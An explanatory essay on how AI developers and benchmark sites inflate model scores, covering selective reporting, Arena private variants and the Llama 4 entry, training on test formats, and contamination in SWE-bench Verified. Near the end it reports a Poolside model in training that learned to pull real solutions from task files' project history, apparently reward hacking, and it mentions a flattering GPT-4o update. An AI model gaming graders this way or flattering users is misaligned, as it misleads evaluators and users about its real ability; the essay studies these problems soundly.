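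Benchmarks usually count every question equally. Haupt and colleagues estimated what it would cost to improve small open models on thousands of questions from common benchmarks. For half of the questions, the cheapest method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a finished model on example answers. For 14%, it was pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text, and those questions cost a median of 29 times as much to improve. A developer trying to raise a simple average would start with the questions that fine-tuning could improve cheaply, whether or not users cared about them.

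The study also compared the questions with a survey of 1,500 workers about where they would welcome AI. Every mathematics question in the sample scored lower on this measure than at least one general-knowledge question. However, an AI model matched the questions to kinds of work, and the comparison left out the interests of scientists and consumers. The models were also far smaller than those on launch scorecards, so the costs may not apply to those models.

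### Why one developer can't easily stop

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said it had optimized "somewhat less" for competition problems in mathematics and computer science, and more for real-world tasks. R&D World still compared the model on competition mathematics and described its performance as "more modest". The model's two scores on AIME 2024, a competition for high school students, were 61.3% and 80.0%, compared with 83.9% and 93.3% for xAI's Grok.

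The damage can't have been great, since the same article praised the model's other results, including 96.2% on another mathematics test. Anthropic also had an obvious motive to play down a benchmark on which it trailed. But a company that stops optimizing for a test still gets compared with others on it.

Competition makes this worse, as the earlier example shows. Suppose two developers can each split their effort equally or put 80% of it into the benchmark. Each earns what its model is worth to users. The developer with the higher score also earns a prize of 0.2, which they share if they tie. The table gives one developer's earnings.

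| | Rival splits equally | Rival targets |
|---|---|---|
| Developer splits equally | 1.51 | 1.41 |
| Developer targets | 1.54 | 1.44 |

Each developer earns more by targeting the benchmark, whatever its rival does. But if both target it, they tie again and each earns 1.44, compared with 1.51 if neither had. Users get 5% less than before. Even a much smaller prize would lead developers to start targeting, because a slightly higher score is enough to win, and raising the score by 4.6% barely affects users. The rival then has to go a little further, and so on.

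In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, an employer can solve such a problem by weakening the reward. Nobody can do that for benchmark scores, because the reward comes from many separate reporters, buyers and investors. Heiner (2026) argues in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* that people keep relying on weak tests because they treat a benchmark's popularity as a substitute for its quality. Recognizing a famous name is easier than judging a benchmark's method, which takes time and expertise.

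Heiner works at Surge AI, which creates its own benchmarks and has an interest in criticizing others. In his talk, he describes scores that keep rising after people's ratings of the model have leveled off and then started to fall. He says marketing pressure, office politics and internal incentives can keep a team pursuing higher scores past that point. His account is plausible and matches the lower rows of the table on attention, but he gives only examples, not measurements of how often this happens.

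### What developers published in 2025

The best data on published scores come from Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026). *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* recorded every benchmark mentioned in the 2025 launch announcements of 11 developers, four of them Chinese and the rest American or European. The 139 releases cited 231 benchmarks between them.

| What they counted | Result |
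|---|---|
| Benchmarks that only one developer used | 63.2% |
| Benchmarks that appeared for only one model | 38.5% |
| Announcements that cited AIME 2025, the most frequent benchmark | 46.8% |
| Announcements that cited HMMT 2025, the 15th most frequent | 16.0% |
| Announcements with LiveCodeBench that presented it as a coding test | 53.7% |
| Benchmarks wholly or partly made by a developer that tested its own model on them | 36 |

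The announcements for two models often had few benchmarks in common, which made it hard to compare the models from the announcements alone. Even AIME 2025, another year's edition of the high school competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

Developers also disagreed about what the tests measured. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding. Baack and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and that Alibaba sometimes listed it under "text". xAI first presented it as coding and later as "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader of two of these announcements might take the same test as evidence of two different abilities.

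Developers made and used 36 of the benchmarks themselves, about 16% of the total, and OpenAI cited ten of its own. A developer that writes a test decides which tasks count and when to publish, so it has an advantage over rivals even if it is scrupulous about training. Baack and colleagues say the practice is growing, based on the 52.8% of the 36 that came out in 2025. Their dates aren't fully reliable, though. The paper lists SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, as a 2025 benchmark, but OpenAI published it in August 2024.

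Cost is one innocent reason for developers to make their own tests. In Heiner's hypothetical estimate, a software engineer earning $250 an hour needs 60 hours to write one good agentic coding task. A benchmark of 1,000 tasks would cost $15 million, and replacing a third of them each year would cost another $5 million. Few universities could pay that. Surge sells this kind of expert work, so Heiner has no reason to understate the figure. The authorship data fit this explanation. Across all the benchmarks in the dataset, 43.9% of authors had industry affiliations and 39.0% had academic ones. Among benchmarks dated 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%.

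Developers kept citing Humanity's Last Exam, a popular benchmark, after a review reported errors in it. In July 2025, the research lab FutureHouse reviewed the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that 29% had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after that review.

Developers may have had a reasonable excuse for continuing to use the exam. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of it, so if the estimate holds for all of those questions, the errors FutureHouse found affect roughly 5% of the whole. That would matter when comparing models whose scores are 2 points apart, but hardly at all when they are 20 points apart. The exam was also new in 2025, and most new benchmarks take some months to catch on, so its mentions would probably have increased in the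 second half of the year regardless of the criticism. The figures show that the criticism didn't stop developers from using the exam, but not whether it made some of them hesitate.

### Telling a story or measuring something new

Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks in announcements less as standard measurements than as "narrative devices", chosen to support a story about progress and their place in the market. Several innocent explanations could also account for much of the evidence.

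Developers need new tests when models gain new abilities. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks in the dataset came out in 2025, when developers were starting to sell agents that carry out long tasks. A quiz from 2023 couldn't have shown whether those agents worked. Old tests also stop being useful as models improve. The host of an Epoch AI podcast said that most benchmarks saturate within months and very good ones last a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, was more optimistic about how long a careful test can last. Burnham cited GPQA, which appeared at the end of 2023 and lasted until the winter of 2025.

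The products also differ. The dataset covers models that produce images, audio and video as well as text, and a developer announcing an image model has no reason to report a speech benchmark. This must explain some of the benchmarks that only one developer used.

Finally, announcements are short, and Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the longer technical documents that developers often publish with them. A model card may include scores missing from the announcement, such as those on safety benchmarks, which none of the announcements reported.

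These explanations account fairly well for the large number of benchmarks but less well for the labels, because LiveCodeBench stayed the same test when xAI moved it to another heading. A developer might honestly think that a coding test also measures reasoning, but the label "Cost-efficient Intelligence" sounds like marketing.

Motives are especially hard to separate when a developer drops a test. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that the benchmark, which it had published, was increasingly contaminated, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The Decoder reported OpenAI's finding that its own GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of the original bug fixes from memory, which is a good reason to stop using the test. The Decoder also saw a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark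 can make rivals, particularly those with open-source models, look better than they are. Both motives could be real, but OpenAI included its own model among the contaminated ones, which makes its stated reason more credible.

Selection can mislead readers even when every published number is correct. Suppose two models are equally good overall, and on each of 20 benchmarks the gap between them is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. If one developer publishes only its five best comparisons, readers will see an average lead of about 3.6 points. Checking the five scores would turn up nothing wrong. Epoch AI found that developers' GPQA scores were close to its own, and that finding is fully compatible with this kind of selection. (Choosing the best of several unreleased versions of a model would add to the effect.)

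How often developers select results this way is still unknown. They sometimes publish unfavorable results, as OpenAI did when its launch post for GPT-6.2 Astra included the Intelligence Index, on which Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.2. Haupt and colleagues list the problem as unsolved even in theory, because developers look for flattering benchmarks while benchmark makers compete to have developers use theirs.

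An outside evaluator could test whether developers drop benchmarks to hide weak results. It would list the benchmarks a developer cited at one launch and separate those it dropped at the next from those it kept. After excluding any that were saturated or contaminated, it would run the new model and its main rivals on both sets. The developer's model should do about as well against rivals on both sets if the developer dropped benchmarks only because it had better ones, but noticeably worse on the dropped set if it was hiding weak results. Baack and colleagues' dataset would supply the lists for 2025, but someone would have to pay for the runs.

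## Testing many private versions and publishing the best

A developer that publishes only its best results from 20 benchmarks can look better than an equally good rival. It can get a similar advantage on a single benchmark by testing many versions of its model and publishing only the one that scores highest. Arena, a site that ranks models by public vote, lets developers test private variants, which are unreleased versions listed under code names, and see their scores before deciding what to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found 27 private variants from Meta on the site in the run-up to the Llama 4 launch.

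Private testing is common, and visitors enjoy it because they can try new models early. By April 2025, LMArena, as the site was then called, had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models, compared with just over 400 public models. Some of these models' code names became famous. Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image first appeared as "Nano-Banana", and Arena used that name when it announced the model's release.

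### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Visitors to Arena compare answers from two unnamed models and can declare a tie. The site ignores votes cast after the models' names appear. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper by the site's organizers, reported that the crowd's votes were highly consistent with those of experts.

A simple count of wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each competitor i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

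P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Suppose models A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. A beats B in two votes out of three, and B beats C equally often. A should then beat C in four votes out of five, even if voters have never compared the two directly.

Nobody knows the strengths, so a program finds the values that make the recorded votes most likely. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar site for scientific questions, explains the calculation as a logistic regression with one strength for each model. A tie counts as half a win for each side. The method uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter, unlike in chess ratings, which change after every game.

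Arena reports the strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings. A model that leads another by D points should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the votes, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%.

Arena's ranking method assumes that each model has one fixed strength, whatever people ask. But real requests change over time, and Arena retires old models. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the requests shifted from one kind of task to another, and found that removing one model halfway through changed the final order. Their example was extreme, since one model beat another 90% of the time on the first task and only 20% on the second, so the effect on the real ranking is probably smaller.

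### Llama 4 on Arena

Meta launched Llama 4 in early April 2025. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the model that followed the 27 private variants entered the public ranking in second place. That model, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a different version from the Maverick model that Meta released for download.

Within days, Arena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results to show what voters had been choosing between, and said it would add the downloadable version and score it separately. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also said that Meta had not interpreted Arena's policy as Arena expected, and that it was updating the policy.

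Meta partly disclosed the difference by including "Experimental" in the name. But people who used the ranking to decide whether to download Llama 4 saw the score of a model they couldn't get.

In a later interview about the launch, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, according to a January 2026 article cited in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026). Branford and Kraft treat this as an admission of manipulation. The Arena entry fits LeCun's description, but his remark doesn't show how many other scores the practice affected, or by how much.

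More votes would have made the Llama 4 score more precise, but it would still have been the score of a different model from the one Meta released. Choosing the best of many private variants is harder to spot, and it can raise a score even when the developer releases exactly the model it tested.

### How much luck the best of many versions gets

Suppose a developer enters N identical copies of a model. Different visitors judge each copy, so the scores vary around the true value with a standard error of σ points. The developer publishes the highest score.

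If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that one copy scores less than x standard errors above the true value is usually written Φ(x), and the chance that all N copies do is Φ(x)ᴺ. For ten copies, this equals one half when Φ(x) is 0.933, which happens at x = 1.5. The best of ten identical copies therefore has an even chance of scoring at least 1.5 standard errors too high, and its average error is 1.54 standard errors upward.

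| Copies tested | Average excess of the best score | Excess if σ = 10 points | Chance of beating an equally good model tested once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 5.6 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 8.5 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 15.4 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 18.7 | 95% |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 20.0 | 96% |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 22.5 | 98% |

The last column doesn't depend on σ. Ten copies and one equally good rival make eleven scores, each equally likely to be the highest, so the rival has a one in eleven chance of coming first.

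Ten points is a realistic standard error for a new model's score. With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point equals about 7 points on Arena's scale, so the standard error of the score is about 11 points. With 3,000 votes, it falls to about 6.

Most of the gain from luck comes from the first few extra copies. Going from one copy to ten adds 15 points when σ is 10, and going from ten to 50 adds only another 7. A model with a 15-point lead wins just 52% of votes, so a visitor would hardly notice the difference, but in a crowded ranking 15 points can cover several places.

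### Lucky scores and versions that voters prefer

The versions a developer enters usually differ in tone, length and training, and voters prefer some of them to others. The published version scores high partly through luck and partly because voters like it better.

Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of τ around their average, and voting adds an error of σ as before. The best-scoring of ten versions beats the average by about 1.54√(τ² + σ²) points. A share τ² / (τ² + σ²) of that lead comes from differences in true scores, and the rest comes from voting error. The table uses σ = 10.

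| Spread of true scores (τ) | Lead of the best-scoring version over the average | Real preference | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 0 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 20 | 34.4 | 27.5 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 48.7 | 43.8 | 4.9 |

The more the versions differ, the bigger the total advantage and the smaller the part that comes from luck.

Votes cast after release reduce or remove the part of a version's lead that came from luck. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to 1,000 old ones, an excess of 15 points from luck falls to about 5 on average. If it counts only the new votes, the excess disappears. But new visitors tend to like the same things as earlier ones, so a version keeps the part of its lead that came from people really preferring it.

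Whether the preferred version is better depends on why people prefer it. Clearer explanations help users, but Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, noted that bulleted lists and answers of a very specific length also tend to win votes. By testing 27 versions, a developer could find the format voters like most and raise its score without improving the model's reasoning or knowledge. Users in OpenAI's trial also seemed to like the flattering GPT-4o update that the company soon had to withdraw.

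This makes it hard to decide whether choosing a well-liked version is benchmark gaming. The developer has found a better model if an Arena score is treated as a measure of which answers people like, but readers who treat it as a measure of general ability have been misled, even though every vote was honest.

### What The Leaderboard Illusion found

Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. To find private variants, they collected about 5,800 match-ups from January to March 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity. Models sometimes misidentify themselves, so the counts may not be exact.

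Google had ten private variants in that period, compared with Meta's 27. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images, for a total of 43. Reka, a small startup, had one, and university labs had none. "The Leaderboard Illusion" also notes that Google took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November and regained it with another model a day later. It describes this as suspicious and hard to explain unless Google was testing several versions at once.

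Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere competes on Arena. The authors disclosed this and explained that the study grew out of a complaint. In 2024, Cohere noticed that Arena seemed to show its Aya Expanse model to visitors less often than commercial rivals, and when it asked why, it learned that other developers were testing several variants privately. The ties to Cohere gave the authors a motive to find fault with Arena, but also first-hand experience of how it treated a smaller developer.

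Cohere's position also let them enter two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, in March 2025 without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The confidence intervals were about 21 points each way, which implies a standard error of about 11 for each score and 15 for the difference, so chance alone could easily produce a 17-point gap.

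They also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B. Both were final candidates for release, and each did slightly better on different benchmarks. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models scored between them. The 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so at least some of it is probably real. A developer without access to Arena's votes might easily have released the version that scored lower.

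Private testing also gives developers data, because they receive the requests that visitors send to their models. The share of requests that Cohere collected rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from Arena and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined.

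Old requests are useful because visitors repeat them. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

### The training experiment

To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a small Cohere model the same amount of further training. Arena conversations made up 0% of the examples for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's usual collection of instructions, mathematics and code.

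The test was ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests that Arena's organizers selected from the site. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size.

| Arena conversations in the training examples | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. The paper concludes that training on Arena data mainly improves performance on Arena-like tests. This is plausible, but MMLU doesn't measure whether the copies also became better at everyday conversation, which is much closer to what Arena contains.

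The researchers called their estimate conservative because they had less data than the big companies and hadn't tuned the training. But the gain might be smaller at OpenAI and Google, which already have enormous numbers of conversations from their own chatbots. The copy without Arena data was also a weak starting point, since it lost more than three-quarters of its comparisons.

### Arena's reply

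Soon after the paper came out, LMArena published *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, in which it accepted some of the paper's recommendations and disputed most of its main claims.

Arena denied that private testing was an unstated policy, citing rules published on 1 March 2024 by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site. Under these rules, developers could test unreleased models anonymously, see the results privately and withdraw a model (LMSYS, 2024). But Arena also promised to "explicitly state" in future that developers could test several variants, so the old rules evidently hadn't made this clear. A small lab could have read the published rules without realizing that it was allowed to enter 27 versions.

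Arena responded to the accusation of favoritism by saying that any developer could enter as many variants as it liked, within the site's capacity, and that larger companies entered more because they built more models. Arena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the charge that Arena deliberately favored big companies, but Meta still had an advantage, because the best of ten scores is likely to be higher by chance than a single score, even if rivals were also allowed ten tries.

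Arena said that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals and that there was no evidence their rankings would differ. It was right about the overlap, but its claim about rankings is less convincing because four models ranked between the copies. A developer free to choose between the two scores would have published the higher one.

Arena said the paper had put open models' share at 8.8%, while Arena's own statistics showed 40.9%. Most of this disagreement came from different definitions. The revised paper gives 8.9% for models whose developers publish everything needed to reproduce them and 29.7% for other open-weight models. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

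Arena also objected to the training experiment because ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by an AI rather than human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its results correlate 98.6% with Arena's rankings. That correlation comes from models that weren't trained for this experiment, and it could weaken once a developer trains on Arena data. The experiment therefore shows that Arena data can greatly improve results on a test made from Arena requests, but not that a company could double its win rate with real voters.

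### The dispute over 100 points

The biggest disagreement was over how much private testing can raise a score. The current version of the paper gives two estimates. In the summary of the results, testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while in the main text, testing 20 raises it by about 50. The two estimates can't come from the same simulation, since testing more variants should never produce a smaller gain.

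*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, suggests where the mismatch came from. It criticizes an earlier simulation that drew random scores from a bell curve around 1200, so the gain depended entirely on the width chosen for the curve. The main text now describes a simulation that generates votes and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them. The 100-point figure is therefore probably left over from the earlier simulation, and the 50-point figure is better supported. Singh and colleagues gave no figure in their conference slides.

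Arena ran its own simulation and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, fairly close to the formula above, which gives about 14. Arena simulated identical models, so its 11-point gain is due entirely to luck, whereas Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants that could differ in true strength.

That difference may account for most of the gap between 11 and 50. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that their observed scores had a standard deviation of about 50 / 1.87 = 27 points. If voting error contributed 10 of those, about 7 points of the gain were luck and 43 came from finding a version that voters preferred. (The standard deviations add as squares, which is why 10 out of 27 accounts for so little.)

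Both sides could therefore be roughly right about the numbers while disagreeing about what counts as a distortion. Arena thinks part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model. The Decoder quoted Arena as calling it "a positive thing" if early testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. But a more popular layout could add many points, and few people would call that a substantial improvement, so Arena went too far when it said that any sizable gain had to come from "substantial model improvements".

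Arena first replied publicly on X that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases, so developers cannot simply report their highest test score. Willison found this disappointing because a developer can release whichever model scored highest. He asked for a footnote beside each leading model with the number of versions the developer had tested and the other versions' scores.

### Arena's rules in late 2026

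Arena changed its rules twice in the months after the dispute. The first column comes from the May 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025) and the second from the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| | May 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several private variants at once | Allowed, within capacity | Allowed, within capacity |
| Withdrawing a private variant | Allowed | Allowed |
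| Scores of unreleased variants | Shown only to the developer | Shown only to the developer |
| Warning label after release | "Provisional", if the developer tested more than ten variants in parallel | "Preliminary", for any model tested privately |
| When the label comes off | After 2,000 new votes | After "enough" new votes |
| Proof that the released model is the tested one | No stated requirement | Written confirmation, if the score appears before general release |

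Under the May 2025 rule, a developer could test ten variants without receiving the label, even though publishing the best score from ten identical copies inflates it by an average of 15 points when σ is 10. Arena introduced a broader "preliminary" label on 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, and many more models now receive it. But readers can no longer tell from the policy how many votes a model needs to lose the label.

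The requirement for written confirmation addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants its score published before general release must make the model available to everyone within two weeks. If Arena finds that the released version is different, it removes the model from the ranking until it can retest the model. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 already contained the same conditions (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They depend on Arena noticing the difference, which may be hard if the developer has changed only the model's style.

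Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing on the site, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

It hasn't adopted their main recommendations, which were to publish the score of every private variant permanently and limit how many a developer may test, for example to three at a time. With σ = 10, testing three identical copies instead of 27 would cut the average excess from 20 points to 8.5, provided the developer couldn't keep replacing them with new ones. Publishing every score would show readers how many attempts the developer had made.

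Developers would probably resist full publication because it would show rivals how their unreleased models were doing. Arena, which also sells evaluations to AI companies, would risk losing some of the early tests that its visitors enjoy. It could publish only the number of variants, which would reveal much less. If a preliminary score with a standard error of 11 points were labeled "best of 27", readers would know that luck might account for as much as 22 points.

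Arena could also remove the luck by dropping votes cast before the release. It has recalculated scores from later votes at least once, in July 2026, when it updated four of Claude Fable 5's scores to include only votes from 1 July onward. Arena gave no reason for the change in its changelog.

Doing this for every new model would delay the scores. Claude Fable 5.1 joined Arena's text ranking on 2 September, a day after its launch, and GPT-6 Astra joined on 11 September, eight days after its launch. Private testing lets Arena collect votes early and publish a score during the launch window. That is when a lucky score gets the most attention and few new votes have come in to correct it.

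## Training towards a known test

Publishing the best of many versions of a model doesn't change what any of them can do. A developer can also train a model with a particular test in mind. Nearly everyone accepts that a company may teach its model mathematics before a mathematics test, but not the answers. Practices that fall between these two are harder to judge.

| Practice | How it raises the score | Does the gain carry over? | What an outsider could look for |
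|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a broad skill | The model can solve more problems of many kinds | Yes, to most tests of the skill | Similar gains on old, new and private tests |
| Training on tasks of the same type | The model learns the style of question along with the subject | Partly | A lead that shrinks when the format changes or rivals get the same practice |
| Building practice environments that copy a benchmark's format | The model learns the tools, the rules and what the grader accepts | To similar environments, and perhaps no further | A drop when the tools or rules change |
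| Training on leaked tasks or answers | The model remembers solutions it might not have found | Little | Recited solutions, or a drop on fresh tasks |

The last column lists clues rather than proof. Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to work from models' scores and answers, and suspicious patterns in these often have an innocent explanation. For example, a model may do worse on a fresh test just because the new questions are harder.

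### Practice with the same type of question

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied training on the test task, which they don't consider misconduct. They compare it to training at altitude, which left runners better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City and which the organizers didn't ban.

The study tested 56 models with up to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same computing power. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point. The older models gained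 far more from the extra training, which suggests that the newer ones had already received similar training.

A further experiment separated knowledge from the effect of question format. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points when models chose from a list of possible answers. When the researchers instead hid the list and measured which answer each model rated most likely, the two groups scored within about a point of each other. The lead on MMLU also fell below a point. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice. That skill helps on any multiple-choice exam but does little for users, who rarely ask questions that way.

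The GSM8K result is more ambiguous. Practicing 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as the test format, so the newer models may really have been better at word problems when released. Giving every model equal practice shows which developer has the better underlying model, but a buyer usually wants to know how the model performs as sold. The method also requires enough access to retrain every model, which outsiders don't have for most of today's leading models.

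### Practice environments

Agents practice on tasks with files, tools and an automatic grader. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 such tasks, for agents that type commands into a computer, with 3,251 tasks from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench. The check covers shared passages, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning.

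This kind of check can catch copied tasks, but it can't show whether the practice improved the model's command-line work in general or only on tasks set up like those in Terminal-Bench. A practice task can have the same tools, layout and grading style as a benchmark task without sharing a sentence with it.

*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, addresses this problem. Each of its 24 groups has five practice tasks and five test tasks set in the same simulated business. The paper warns that if the practice tasks demonstrate the test procedure, any improvement may be "template reuse". The benchmark therefore spreads the rules across the practice tasks and combines them in new ways in the test tasks. An evaluator could do the same with a well-known benchmark by keeping its tools and changing its rules. A model that had learned only the template should then lose more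 points than one that had learned to do the work.

A model can also learn to game a benchmark without anyone intending it. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a model in training at their company, Poolside. Over one weekend, its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software work, jumped 20% to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because the model's other scores hadn't jumped. The task files still included each software project's history, where a model can find the real solution, and training that rewards success also rewards finding the solution there.

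### Leaked tasks and close copies

Developers usually search their training data for benchmark questions and remove them, but most filters look for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", which are worded differently from a test question but teach a model enough to solve it. For example, one problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The researchers found a function in the training data that does the same job with different code.

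They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data, covering 1% of the data from the first stage of training and all of it from later stages. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together caught 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Many of these duplicates probably aren't leaks, since many programmers independently write code for common tasks such as flattening a list. But the search also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since fixed the error.

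To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves.

| Benchmark | Training material | Gain on the half it practiced | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning puzzles) | Exact or reworded copies | About 20 points | About 20 points |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 17 | 2 |
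| MBPP | Reworded copies | 9 | 7 |

The results in the last column are mostly discouraging for evaluators who publish half of their tasks and hide the rest. They would expect a contaminated model to score much higher on the public half. That happened with exact copies of MBPP problems, but on MuSR scores rose equally on both halves. Hiding test tasks stops a model from memorizing the answers, but practice on similar public tasks can still raise its score.

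The gain on unseen MuSR questions was 10 to 11 points when the training data contained a more realistic share of duplicates. The team based that share on other benchmarks because it found no MuSR duplicates in the data it searched, so Olmo's own MuSR score may not have been inflated.

Spiesberger and colleagues also found that the gains mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks, but this finding is less certain. The benchmark they paired with MuSR was so hard that Olmo scored 28% on it, against about 24% for random guessing, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. The benchmark they paired with ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, consists of science questions.

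New tasks, the usual remedy, can still contain old material. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 software projects created after the reported training cutoffs of three models. Depending on the model, 68 to 82 of the projects showed strong signs of memorization, probably because new projects reuse older code. The statistical threshold was 5%, so chance alone would flag about 29 projects, and the true number may be nearer 40 or 50.

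Some recent models also reproduce public code at length. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asked models to build 186 programs from written specifications, then measured what share of the 12-token sequences in their code also appeared in the original public versions. For Claude Fable 5, the share was above 50% on 30 programs and above 75% on 13. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 had similar results. Ordinary coding habits are an unlikely explanation, because eight other models never exceeded 50%. The original programs were already public, so the overlap doesn't mean Anthropic trained on the benchmark.

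Tasks based on public code don't always lead to copying. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 with the original code changes and found little similarity. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since a model could reuse a memorized approach in different code.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, the model gets a bug report and the code as it was before programmers fixed the bug. Hidden tests then check that the model's change fixes the bug and breaks nothing else. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in February 2026, and the company wanted to know whether limits in the models or flaws in the tasks explained the slow progress.

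OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required a particular way of writing the fix. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention. Passing one task required creating a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the bug report.

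About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 84%, only 3 points above the record. A model trained on the original fixes could score higher because it might reproduce the required names. Contamination therefore distorts results most on the faulty tasks, where skill alone is of little use.

OpenAI noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning included a rough recollection of which software version had introduced it. The record rose six points, or 30 tasks, so memory could account for a gain of that size, though OpenAI didn't show that it did.

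To see how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one of its own and two from rivals, for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the correct fixes and could have revealed them, so a second AI checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI published striking examples but no overall rate.

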